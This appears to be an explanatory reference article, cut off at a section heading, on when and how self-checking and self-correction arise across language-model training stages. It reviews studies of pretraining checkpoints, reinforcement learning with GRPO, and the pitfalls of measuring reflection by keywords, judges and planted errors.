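# When self-checking appears in the training of language models, and what that means for oversight

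## What self-checking means and how a language model is trained

A large language model is self-checking when it writes that a step in its work may be wrong, tests the step and sometimes changes it. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and most self-checking appears there. Where self-checking comes from became a widely discussed question after the Chinese company DeepSeek described, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an "aha moment" in the training of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

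Suppose a model has to count the pens in six boxes of 17, plus five loose ones. It writes:

> 17 × 6 = 92, and 92 + 5 = 97. Wait, let me check the product. 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 17 × 6 is 102, not 92. The total is 107.

Studies often merge four things that this trace helps to separate. The first is *reflective words*, which here are "Wait" and "let me check". Such words can also appear in text that checks nothing, such as a recipe that tells the cook to wait.

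It also contains *explicit reflection* ("not 92"), which is text stating that an earlier step is or may be wrong. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) further distinguishes between noticing an error and finding its cause. The pen-counting example includes both, but the model could instead have written "that looks wrong" and started again.

*Self-correction* means turning a wrong answer into a right one without outside feedback, as in the change from 97 to 107. A model can do this without any reflective words, by simply writing the right total a line later. Explicit reflection doesn't guarantee self-correction either, since the model might have doubted 92, reworked the product and got 92 again.

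*Functional verification* is checking that discriminates, so that wrong answers get changed and right ones stay. No single trace can show it. A model that doubted everything it wrote would also have fixed the pens, and on the next problem it might have talked itself out of a right answer. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) supplies two measures for this. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a model's answer is right after self-correction if it was right before. The critique score, CS, is the probability that it is right afterwards if it was wrong before. Accuracy after checking is then:

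Acc₂ = Acc₁ × CL + (1 − Acc₁) × CS

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly at first, and checking corrects 30% of its errors. If it keeps 90% of its right answers, its accuracy rises to 66%. If it keeps only 75% of them, its accuracy falls to 57%, and more rounds of checking do not recover the loss. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the share of right answers kept (CL) and the share of errors corrected (CS) as constant from round to round. Under that assumption, accuracy settles at CS / (1 − CL + CS), which is 75% for the model that keeps 90% of its right answers and about 55% for the one that keeps 75%.

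Many papers call all of this metacognition, the psychologists' word for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition of the word for language models. Papers use it loosely, often for plain reflection and revision, so the narrower terms are safer.

### The stages of training

Developers usually train a reasoning model in four stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in a very large body of text. This objective doesn't measure whether answers are right, but the text includes people correcting themselves, so a model could learn to do the same at this stage.

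This stage produces the base model, which may now be trained on more than ordinary web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. The base models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then on 100 billion more in a phase called midtraining, for which the team deliberately included instructions and thinking traces. Finding reflection in such a base model therefore doesn't show that it came from ordinary web text.

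Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model learns to imitate example responses, and for reasoning models the examples now come largely from other models. For Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, the team assembled about 2.3 million examples, with much of the reasoning text generated by the earlier reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model trained on such text will learn to write "Wait" in the places where the word appears in its examples, whether or not this helps it check its work.

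Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters (weights) and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, so the model being trained learns from the differences between a strong reasoner's responses and a weak one's. If the strong reasoner checks its work better, DPO could teach checking even though no one labelled it.

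In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of learning from examples, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between the required tags, but the rules did not constrain what the reasoning contained. Under such a scheme, self-checking increases the reward only if it leads to more right answers.

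The usual algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a further network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with one another. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero), each attempt receives a reward r, and its advantage A is:

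A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. When all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the problem provides no training signal.

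Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt contains "Wait, let me check", training makes those words more likely along with the rest of the attempt, even if the check did nothing. Over many problems, a useless phrase should appear about as often in wrong attempts, so the increases and decreases in its likelihood should cancel out, but the signal for any one phrase is weak.

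A separate problem is that the original formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that, with equal advantages, each token in a wrong 2,000-token attempt receives half the penalty of each token in a wrong 1,000-token attempt. Responses can therefore grow longer during training without any improvement in checking, though people often read growing length as a sign of reflection. They also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes in favour of this division that a hard problem which only a few attempts solve can carry a strong training signal. Ettinger and colleagues removed both divisions from their version and normalised by the token count of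 the whole batch instead.

The order of the stages varies. Olmo 3 Think goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR, whereas post-training for Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). DeepSeek-R1-Zero and a research variant called Olmo 3 RL-Zero went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. These direct runs are useful because they have no SFT stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Two models that both started self-checking during reinforcement learning may therefore have had quite different training before it.

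### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save partway through training. Anyone who has checkpoints from different stages can ask each one the same questions and plot how the answers change. Many developers publish only the finished model. The open-weight model Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base model to compare it with.

The Allen Institute's OLMo models made this kind of research possible for outsiders. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, one every 1,000 training steps, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with thousands. Olmo 3 also came with intermediate checkpoints and the final model of each stage. The institute published the training data too, which matters nearly as much because a researcher who finds a checkpoint writing "Wait, that's wrong" can look up what similar text the model had already been trained on.

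### Being able to check, and checking unprompted

The rest of this reference is about the stage of training at which self-checking arises and whether it arises gradually or abruptly. Both answers depend on what counts as having the behaviour, because a model may be able to check its work when prompted but never do so on its own.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model corrects errors in its own reply as reliably as it corrects the same errors in a user's message. For example, the wrong answer 3 to the sum 1 + 1 is placed either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui plants the errors because a model that leaves a natural mistake uncorrected may simply not know the right answer. A model that corrects the user's 3 but not its own evidently knows the sum. Tsui scores the gap as one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy on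 its own errors to its accuracy on the user's, so a model that recovers from 20% of its own errors and 80% of the user's would score 0.75.

Prompts also vary in how strongly they hint at an error. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) shows a model faulty reasoning followed by nothing, "Wait,", or "Wait, I made a mistake". The last prompt reveals that there is an error, so it mainly tests whether the model can fix an error rather than notice one.

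In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) look for a similar division inside the network. They distinguish a reasoning mechanism, such as verifying a result or backtracking, from the heuristic that determines when to use it. They induce a given behaviour in a base model by adding a signal to its internal activity, and use the finished reasoning model to decide when to add it.

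If the ability to self-check and the habit of using it are separable, they can arise at different times. Pretraining might supply the ability gradually, and a later stage might supply the habit, perhaps quickly. A study that prompts models to check their work and one that counts only unprompted checks could then correctly give different dates for when self-checking appears in the same model. Widely spaced checkpoints also make a steady rise between them look like a jump.

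### Three ways to measure it

The easiest way to measure self-checking is to count keywords. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) marks a response as self-reflective if it contains any term on a list that includes "wait", "recheck" and "try again". In the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, "wait" made up about 97% of the matches. Liu and colleagues, in their work on R1-Zero-like training, leave "wait" and "try again" off their list because both often appear without any reflection. Keyword counts from different studies can therefore measure almost entirely different things.

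Their stricter list also produces false matches. One response matched because it described a search procedure in which the solver should increase a number and "check again", although no step was in doubt. Word counts also miss checks phrased in other words. Model families use different phrases (Llama models tend to use "think again"), so comparing word counts between families partly compares their style.

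Other researchers ask a second language model to judge whether a text contains reflection. The judge can catch a recheck that uses no stock phrase, but what it counts as reflection depends heavily on its instructions. Under the prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a step counts only if it refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning. Liu and colleagues' prompt also includes implicit reflection, such as considering another approach. If a model switches from algebra to trial and error without comment, that reasoning shift would probably count under the looser prompt but would not count under the strict one.

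Judges make plain mistakes as well. A model looking for the greatest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500 tried 496, found that it is not divisible by 3, and moved on to 492. The judge labelled this self-reflection, though it is ordinary search. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the judge with the word list, so that each could catch some of the other's errors. Long texts are harder still. *ConCISE* (2025) reports that its judge did worse on chains of more than 5,000 tokens, and it used hand annotation for all chains above 3,000 tokens in one comparison.

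On three tasks with human labels, the judge in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* found only 61 to 76% of the reflections present, but 95 to 100% of those it reported were real. Missing the same share at every checkpoint would have little effect on the trend. If later checkpoints word their reflections more clearly, however, the judge will detect a larger share of them, and part of the measured rise in reflection will come from clearer wording.

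To test whether checking achieved anything, which neither words nor judges can show, researchers start the model from an error and see whether it still reaches the right answer. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* attributes every right answer in this test to reflection, and calls the reflection implicit when the text doesn't mention a mistake. This method counts corrections that the model makes without mentioning them, but it also counts some right answers that didn't come from correcting the error.

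One of its examples asks how early Toby will be at the airport if he has 60 minutes, needs 30 to finish a book and 10 for the journey. The model answers 30. After the added "Wait," it writes "That's not right", subtracts the 10-minute journey from 30 and gets the correct answer, 20. But the 30 it starts from is the reading time, and the model never uses the 60 minutes. If Toby had 70 minutes, the same steps would still give 20, which would be wrong. In another example, the model calculates that a mixture of drinks contains 14.67 litres of water, and reaches the correct answer of 15 only by rounding up because, it says, nobody can have 14.67 litres of water.

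Accuracy after an error also rises when a model gets better at the task, since a model that can solve the problem from scratch may ignore the faulty reasoning it is given. These tests also start only from wrong answers, so they measure something like the critique score but not the confidence level. A checkpoint that changed its answer every time the word "Wait" appeared could therefore look like a good checker.

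## Pretraining checkpoints tested with planted errors

The most direct evidence that self-checking starts before reinforcement learning comes from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (April 2025). Researchers at the company Essential AI gave wrong reasoning to 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 and measured how often each one still reached the right answer. All 40 come from the main stage of pretraining, before any midtraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Nineteen are from the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, ten from the 13B model and eleven from the 32B model. The earliest, a 7B checkpoint, had trained on 38 billion tokens, about 1% of that model's eventual total.

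### Where the wrong reasoning comes from

The researchers built their tests from six existing datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned-up version of it. Two more datasets come from CruxEval. The task in cruxeval-o is to work out what a short Python function returns for a given input, and the task in cruxeval-i is to find an input that would produce a given output. BIG-Bench Hard contains 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

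In what the paper calls situational reflection, the wrong reasoning comes from another source. For GSM8K, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each correct solution as a small Python program, changed one thing in it and turned the program back into prose. The seven kinds of change included multiplying the starting number, altering the last calculation and leaving out a step. The 1,319 problems gave 9,233 altered solutions, and the researchers discarded 163 in which the final answer had not changed. For CruxEval, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The researchers ran the code to confirm that the answer was wrong, and discarded any reasoning that mentioned the right answer or hinted at an error.

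TriviaQA needs a different method because its questions involve no reasoning steps. The model reads a passage that resembles the correct source but lacks the answer. To succeed, it has to know the answer already and disregard the passage, which involves little if any checking.

In the other version, self-reflection, each checkpoint receives its own failed attempts. To compare checkpoints of the same size on the same questions, the researchers kept only the questions that every one of those checkpoints had failed. This left the 32B checkpoints with only 50 of their own errors on GSM8K-Platinum, compared with 8,223 planted ones.

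In both versions, the prompt ends with the cue "Wait," and the model continues. Some of the continuations look like real checking. In one problem, Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The planted solution works out both costs but gives only the radiator's $80 as the total. A 7B checkpoint, about 9% of the way through training, wrote "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?", noticed that the mechanic's fee was missing, and reached the right total of $230.

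### How often the checkpoints recovered

DeepSeek-V3 judged which responses named a mistake. Any other response with a right answer counted as implicit reflection. This judge missed 24 to 39% of the reflections in human-labelled responses, so some explicit corrections are counted as implicit, which makes the implicit figures somewhat too high.

With planted errors, 231 of the 240 pairs of dataset and checkpoint produced at least one right answer, and the nine failures were all on cruxeval-i. With the models' own errors, 154 pairs did. Requiring only one right answer is a weak test, partly because GSM8K gives a checkpoint 9,070 chances to get one. Also, seven of the puzzle types in BIG-Bench Hard have only two possible answers, so a model that switches from the wrong one is always right.

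The paper also reports some ability to self-correct "in about 64.2% of task attempts". But that figure is the share of dataset-checkpoint pairs with at least one success (154 of 240), so the share of attempts that succeeded could be far lower.

The trends over training are more informative. The researchers estimated the compute behind each checkpoint as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and correlated their results with the logarithm of that compute. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

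| Dataset | Planted errors: right answer | Planted errors: names a mistake | Own errors: right answer | Own errors: names a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| cruxeval-i | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| cruxeval-o | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

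For planted errors, the correlation between accuracy and log compute averages 0.76. Most of the growth in accuracy comes from responses that point out a mistake. On GSM8K, the rate of correct answers that don't point out a mistake has a correlation of only 0.01 with log compute. On TriviaQA, this correlation is 0.62, as expected for a task that mostly measures knowledge.

When the errors are the models' own, how often they name a mistake still rises with compute, at an average of 0.72, but accuracy rises less, at an average of 0.36. More training made the checkpoints much more likely to call their own answers wrong, but only a little more likely to correct them.

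### What the cue contributes

Since every prompt ended with "Wait,", the cue itself might have done the work. The researchers therefore ran two controls with the planted errors of GSM8K-Platinum: condition A, with no cue, and condition B, with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy rose with pretraining even in condition A, and the results for "Wait," fell between the two. They also fitted a simple formula:

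acc_Wait = e × acc_B + (1 − e) × i_acc_A

Here e is the share of responses to "Wait," that name a mistake, acc_B is the accuracy in condition B, and i_acc_A is the accuracy from implicit reflection in condition A.

Accuracy after "Wait," can rise because a model names mistakes more often, because it fixes them more often when told of them, or both. As a hypothetical example, suppose an early checkpoint names a mistake in 20% of its responses, gets 30% right when told of the mistake, and gets 5% right with no cue. Its accuracy after "Wait," is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%. Suppose a later checkpoint names a mistake in 60% of its responses, gets 50% right when told, and still gets 5% right with no cue. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%. If only the naming had improved, accuracy would have reached 20%, and if only the fixing had improved, it would have reached 14%.

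Part of the formula is true by definition, because any accuracy can be split into responses that name a mistake and responses that don't. The experiment adds the finding that models that raised a doubt on their own did about as well as models told of the mistake. The paper concludes from this that explicit reflection causes the gain. That is plausible, but the match also suggests that the models' doubts were not very selective. If checkpoints had raised doubts mainly where they could identify the error, they should have done better on those problems than condition B does on all problems.

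Success in condition A may not be reflection, since a model can ignore the faulty reasoning and solve the problem from scratch. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in finished reasoning models, which often answer correctly after a planted error. One variant of its test ends the reasoning immediately after the error, so the model has to answer without writing a correction. Another instructs the model to revisit the reasoning and rely on it. Essential AI did not run comparable variants on the OLMo 2 checkpoints.

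### Noticing before correcting

On cruxeval-i, checkpoints began to identify their own mistakes much earlier in training than they began to fix them. The paper suggests that self-reflection naturally comes before self-correction. The gap between 0.72 and 0.36 for own errors also suggests this order.

The own-error sets favour this order in any case. A model that followed every "Wait," with a complaint would get a perfect score for noticing errors, while right answers are rare because the sets contain only questions that even the most trained checkpoint of that size had failed. This excludes questions that the model learned to solve halfway through pretraining, which might have been the best place to see correction develop.

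The measure of noticing is also loose. One of the paper's examples asks for the output of a function that returns "yesyes". The planted reasoning wrongly claims that the function also removes the last character, and gives "yesye". A 32B checkpoint trained on 3.6 trillion tokens responded that the function was "not correct, because it should remove the last character", and answered "yesye". The paper presents this as an example of explicit reflection, even though the response repeats the planted error and faults the code instead of the reasoning.

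Work on finished models complicates the order further. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examined 15,200 reasoning traces from four families of instruction-tuned models and found that self-correction fails mainly because the models don't notice their errors as they go. Even when shown where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. If noticing came first and was largely in place by the end of pretraining, failure to notice should not be the main obstacle in these models. The two results are compatible if models learn early to find errors when prompted but remain weak at noticing them unprompted.

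### Gradual or sudden

The abstract of Essential AI's paper describes an ability that "appears early and improves steadily over time". The correlations cannot establish that the ability improves steadily. Two hypothetical patterns, applied to the sizes and token counts of the same 40 checkpoints, show why.

In the first pattern, accuracy is zero for the 20 checkpoints with the least compute and jumps to a fixed level for the other 20. Its correlation with log compute is about 0.79, even though accuracy does not rise steadily. In the second, accuracy depends only on model size, rising by the same amount from 7B to 13B and from 13B to 32B, and never changes during training. Here the correlation is about 0.75. The reported average correlation for planted errors is 0.76.

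The second pattern scores so well because size and compute rise together in this sample. The 13 checkpoints with the least compute are all 7B models, and the seven with the most are all 32B models. A pooled correlation therefore mixes the effects of longer training and larger model size. The paper's additional results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models compare six finished models from 0.5B to 72B, so they concern size alone.

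Telling a smooth rise from a sudden jump requires closely spaced checkpoints of a single model. The 7B checkpoints Essential AI tested are about 40 billion tokens apart up to 391 billion tokens and about 390 billion apart after that, so a jump late in training could easily fall between two of them. Essential AI tested only one 13B checkpoint and two 32B checkpoints from the first trillion tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, sampled about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model. Single checkpoints can also be erratic, and Essential AI left one 32B checkpoint out of a related plot because it was an outlier.

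Better evidence for gradual change comes from a test in the paper's appendix that requires no cue and no written response. The researchers took the faulty reasoning for GSM8K-Platinum problems, attached either the wrong answer that follows from it or the right answer that contradicts it, and measured each version's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. The checkpoints consistently assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer, so without a cue these models tend to continue the mistake. But the gap narrowed over pretraining, and for some 32B checkpoints it was close to zero. Unlike a count of right answers, this measure can register progress before the model's output changes.

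*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides similar evidence for Olmo 3, with separate results for each model size. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes at each layer for each token. The researchers trained probes to identify what is true. For the 7B model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and to 0.105 at the end of the second. For the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage.

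So information about truth becomes easier for a probe to read from the network as pretraining goes on. A model would need such information to notice its own errors, but a probe can also detect information that the model never uses. These figures don't rule out a sudden jump between two checkpoints.

### A base model that rarely reflects

All of these tests gave the model a planted error. *From Emergence to Control* (June 2025) examined how a base model handles ordinary problems. It compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that had completed pretraining, with a version fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the fine-tuned model reflected in almost every response. The base model reflected in about 0.6% of responses, by the count of reflective words described earlier. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found reflection in base models before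 any reinforcement learning.

The paper illustrates spontaneous reflection in the base model with a response in 14 numbered steps about a sequence of integers. Step 8 matches the word list because it begins "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". The final answer is 2, but the correct answer is 504. At rates this low, a few accidental matches could account for much of the total.

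The researchers tested whether the base model could reflect more often by giving it the fine-tuned model's reasoning, up to the point where that model wrote "wait", and letting it continue. Reflection rose to 18.6%. This large increase involved no training, so the base model must already have been able to produce reflective text in the right context.

It is less clear whether the base model recognised a need to check. The borrowed text is in the style of a reasoning model and sometimes stops after a word such as "But", which "wait" naturally follows. The paper does not report how often the base model reflects when the borrowed text stops at a point where the fine-tuned model did not reflect, a comparison that would help answer the question. Even with the borrowed text, the base model failed to reflect in more than four out of five cases.

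The researchers also compared hidden states at the token just before a reflection with those at the same kinds of token, such as full stops, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. On a two-dimensional map, the two groups separate in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. They overlap considerably in the early layers and separate most clearly in the last layer.

The paper calls this strong evidence that the capacity for self-reflection develops in pretraining, but it may be weaker than that. Hidden states are used to predict what comes next, so states that precede "wait" should differ from states that precede other words, especially in the final layers. The same map would probably also show a separation for states that precede "therefore".

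An intervention gives firmer ground. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average non-reflective state from the average reflective one, which gave a direction v. They then pushed each hidden state h along it while the model worked:

new h = h + α × v × ⟨h, v⟩

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h already points along v, and α sets the strength of the push. With a positive α, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.5% to 36.9% for the 1.5B base model and from 44.8% to 56.8% for the 7B base model. Adding "wait" to the 7B model's answers to make it continue raised its accuracy only to 46.0%, although its responses were longer. The direction therefore captures something useful for mathematics, even in models that the researchers had not trained to reason. But the experiment does not show that the extra right answers came from corrected errors. On graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's accuracy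 fell slightly, from 16.2% to 14.8%.

None of this dates the ability, because the study has only the finished base model and no checkpoints.

### Olmo 3 and the arrival of "wait"

A later study, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), measured how often Olmo 3 7B wrote "wait" at checkpoints across its training, using sampled answers to MATH500 problems. At three checkpoints in the first stage of pretraining, the model wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was about a hundred times higher after midtraining, at 4.03, and reached 4.94 in the finished base model. The Olmo 3 team also added thinking traces during midtraining.

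Other base models fit the same explanation. MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, whose pretraining mixtures include reasoning data, wrote "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. The base model of OLMo 2 7B wrote it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-32B never wrote it in 424,454 tokens.

Essential AI found that self-checking starts early in pretraining, while Kou and colleagues found that it appears abruptly, but the two studies measure different things. Essential AI supplied the "Wait," and tested what the model could do next. Kou and colleagues tested whether the model would write the word itself. OLMo 2 could make some use of the cue early in pretraining, yet even its finished 7B base model rarely produces it. In these models, the ability to use the cue seems to develop separately from the habit of writing it.

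The jump could have been gradual within midtraining, because Kou and colleagues had only one checkpoint from that stage. The first-stage checkpoints also solved at most 0.1% of the problems, against 35.7% after midtraining, and a model that can hardly attempt a problem produces little work to question. Midtraining changed the model's mathematical ability and its vocabulary at the same time, so comparing the stages cannot show which training examples caused the rise.

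Kou and colleagues also ran the check that Essential AI's design lacks. They gave the finished Olmo 3 base model correct partial solutions, along with copies containing one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. It did so after 47.1% of the solutions with an error (the hit rate, H) and after 19.9% of those without one (the false-alarm rate, F). A standard measure of discrimination combines the two:

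d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A model that wrote "wait" equally often in both cases would score 0, and this one scores 0.77. So before any reinforcement learning, the word already carries some information about whether a step is wrong, but the model misses more than half of the errors and raises a false alarm after one correct solution in five. Of these pretraining studies, this one comes closest to measuring functional verification. But it covers only one finished base model, after midtraining on thinking traces, and it doesn't record whether the model kept or changed the step after raising a doubt.

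### What the pretraining text already contained

If Olmo 3 learned to write "wait" from thinking traces, OLMo 2 might have learned its early corrections from similar text. Essential AI's researchers were surprised to find so much explicit self-reflection in models trained on what they call organic web data, and they did not say which texts had taught it. The web dataset they cite dates from 2024, too early to include output from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, but it could include forum posts in which people correct themselves, or worked solutions with a false start.

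It could also contain older AI output. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the pretraining text of OLMo 2 includes transcripts of AI assistants, although it names a different dataset, Dolma 1.7, as the source. In such transcripts, assistants often apologise for a mistake and try again after a user objects. A model could learn from them that an apology and a new answer tend to follow objections, of which "Wait," is a mild example.

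A controlled experiment would settle whether pretraining on corrected errors is enough to produce self-correction, and one exists for a much simpler kind of sequence than text. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) trained models to write out peptides, short chains of amino acids. During pretraining, the researchers planted wrong amino acids and followed them with a special reflection token. The resulting models used the token on their own. In one case, a model wrote R, then the token, then K, the correct amino acid.

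When the researchers introduced the token only in fine-tuning, the model never used it. With more planted errors in pretraining, use of the token rose from 2.3% to 4.46% and precision improved. Even then, 67.8% of the reflections left the original answer unchanged.

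## How often models reflect as reinforcement learning proceeds

Many base models can reflect but seldom do so unprompted. The best-known record of how that frequency changes under reinforcement learning is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025). DeepSeek's team tracked how often DeepSeek-R1-Zero used reflective words over about 10,000 training steps.

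### Two curves from one run

Three experts each suggested reflective words, and the team merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count of these words rose gradually, to between five and seven times its starting level. By contrast, "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

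The same run therefore supports both the claim that reflection grows gradually and the claim that it arrives abruptly. The graph for all ten words runs to 14,000 and the graph for "wait" to 1,400, so even the late spikes in "wait" are a small part of the total and hardly change its shape. The total could also look smooth if each of the ten words jumped at a different time, because ten small steps would look like a slope on a noisy graph.

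DeepSeek's team concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages, but a change of wording could produce the same pattern. If a model switched from "but let me check" to "wait, let me check", the count for "wait" would jump even though the model was checking no more often than before. The total would stay the same because "but" is also on the list of counted words.

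Around that time, at step 8,200, DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and responses became markedly longer, according to the main article. The spikes in "wait" may be due more to the new limit than to a stage of learning. Even under constant conditions, if reward keeps multiplying the frequency of a rare behaviour, the behaviour can go unnoticed for a long time and then seem to surge. With only one run, there is no way to tell whether the use of "wait" would rise sharply at the same step again.

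### Correcting for longer responses

The supplement mentions no adjustment for response length, and the graphs run into the thousands, which suggests they show raw counts. This matters because R1-Zero's responses grew in length at least as fast as its reflective words grew in number. In their paper on R1-Zero-like training, Liu and colleagues gave the same 500 problems from the MATH dataset to R1-Zero and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero's correct responses were on average 8.0 times as long as the base model's, and its incorrect ones were 7.9 times as long.

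If reflective words rose five- to sevenfold while length rose eightfold, reflective words per token fell by 12% to 38%. This comparison is rough, since the two teams may have used different problems. Still, the gradual curve cannot show that reflection took up a growing share of R1-Zero's reasoning. "But" and "however" appear in almost any long argument, and "evaluate" is ordinary mathematical vocabulary, so the count of listed words would rise with length even if the model never doubted a step.

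The number of reflections per problem may still matter, because each one is a chance to catch an error. Response length also cannot easily explain the curve for "wait", since a word that was nearly absent would still be uncommon after an eightfold increase. A count per 1,000 tokens, as Kou and colleagues used for Olmo 3, would have separated more frequent reflection from longer responses.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

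Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, several groups reported "aha moments" in much smaller models. In a February 2025 pilot study, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether the base models behind such projects already reflected. They put 500 MATH problems of all difficulty levels into prompt templates from earlier reinforcement learning projects, using whichever template each model followed better. They then sampled eight responses per problem at each of ten temperatures, which control how random the output is, for a total of 40,000 responses per model.

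The researchers searched the models' responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They did not search for "wait", either here or in their later paper. They found reflective phrases in base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families, but none in Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen2.5 models used them most, and higher temperatures generally produced more of them. The pilot study calls this an aha moment at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning begins.

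The pilot study did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, so its result did not yet apply to R1-Zero itself. In a later paper, Liu and colleagues ran that model with R1-Zero's template and found that it also reflected. In one response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

The model could have learned this from its pretraining text. DeepSeek trained it on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but acknowledges in the *Nature* supplement that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's team also believes the mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to a large amount of reasoning text.

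These studies provide less evidence about how common reflection was, because their main graphs count a problem as showing reflection if at least one of its eight responses does. If each response had an independent 2% chance of showing reflection, about 15% of problems would count. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model.

Much of the early reflection did not help either. In responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Liu and colleagues found that some reflections confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, while others changed a right answer to a wrong one or repeated without ever reaching a valid answer. They call the last two kinds *superficial self-reflection*. In one case the model correctly found that x = 12, then reconsidered and changed the answer to x = 4.

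For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong responses at every temperature. The pilot study takes this as a sign that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection, but the evidence is weak. With the same template, this model answers 33% of the MATH500 problems correctly, so if its reflections were spread evenly over all its responses, about two-thirds would appear in wrong ones. Hard problems could also cause both the reflection and the wrong answer.

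The two studies refute the idea that reinforcement learning created R1-Zero's reflection from nothing, but not the more modest claim that it changed how often the model reflects and in what form. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, so if training later makes reflection common, we should expect to find some in the base model.

### What makes responses longer

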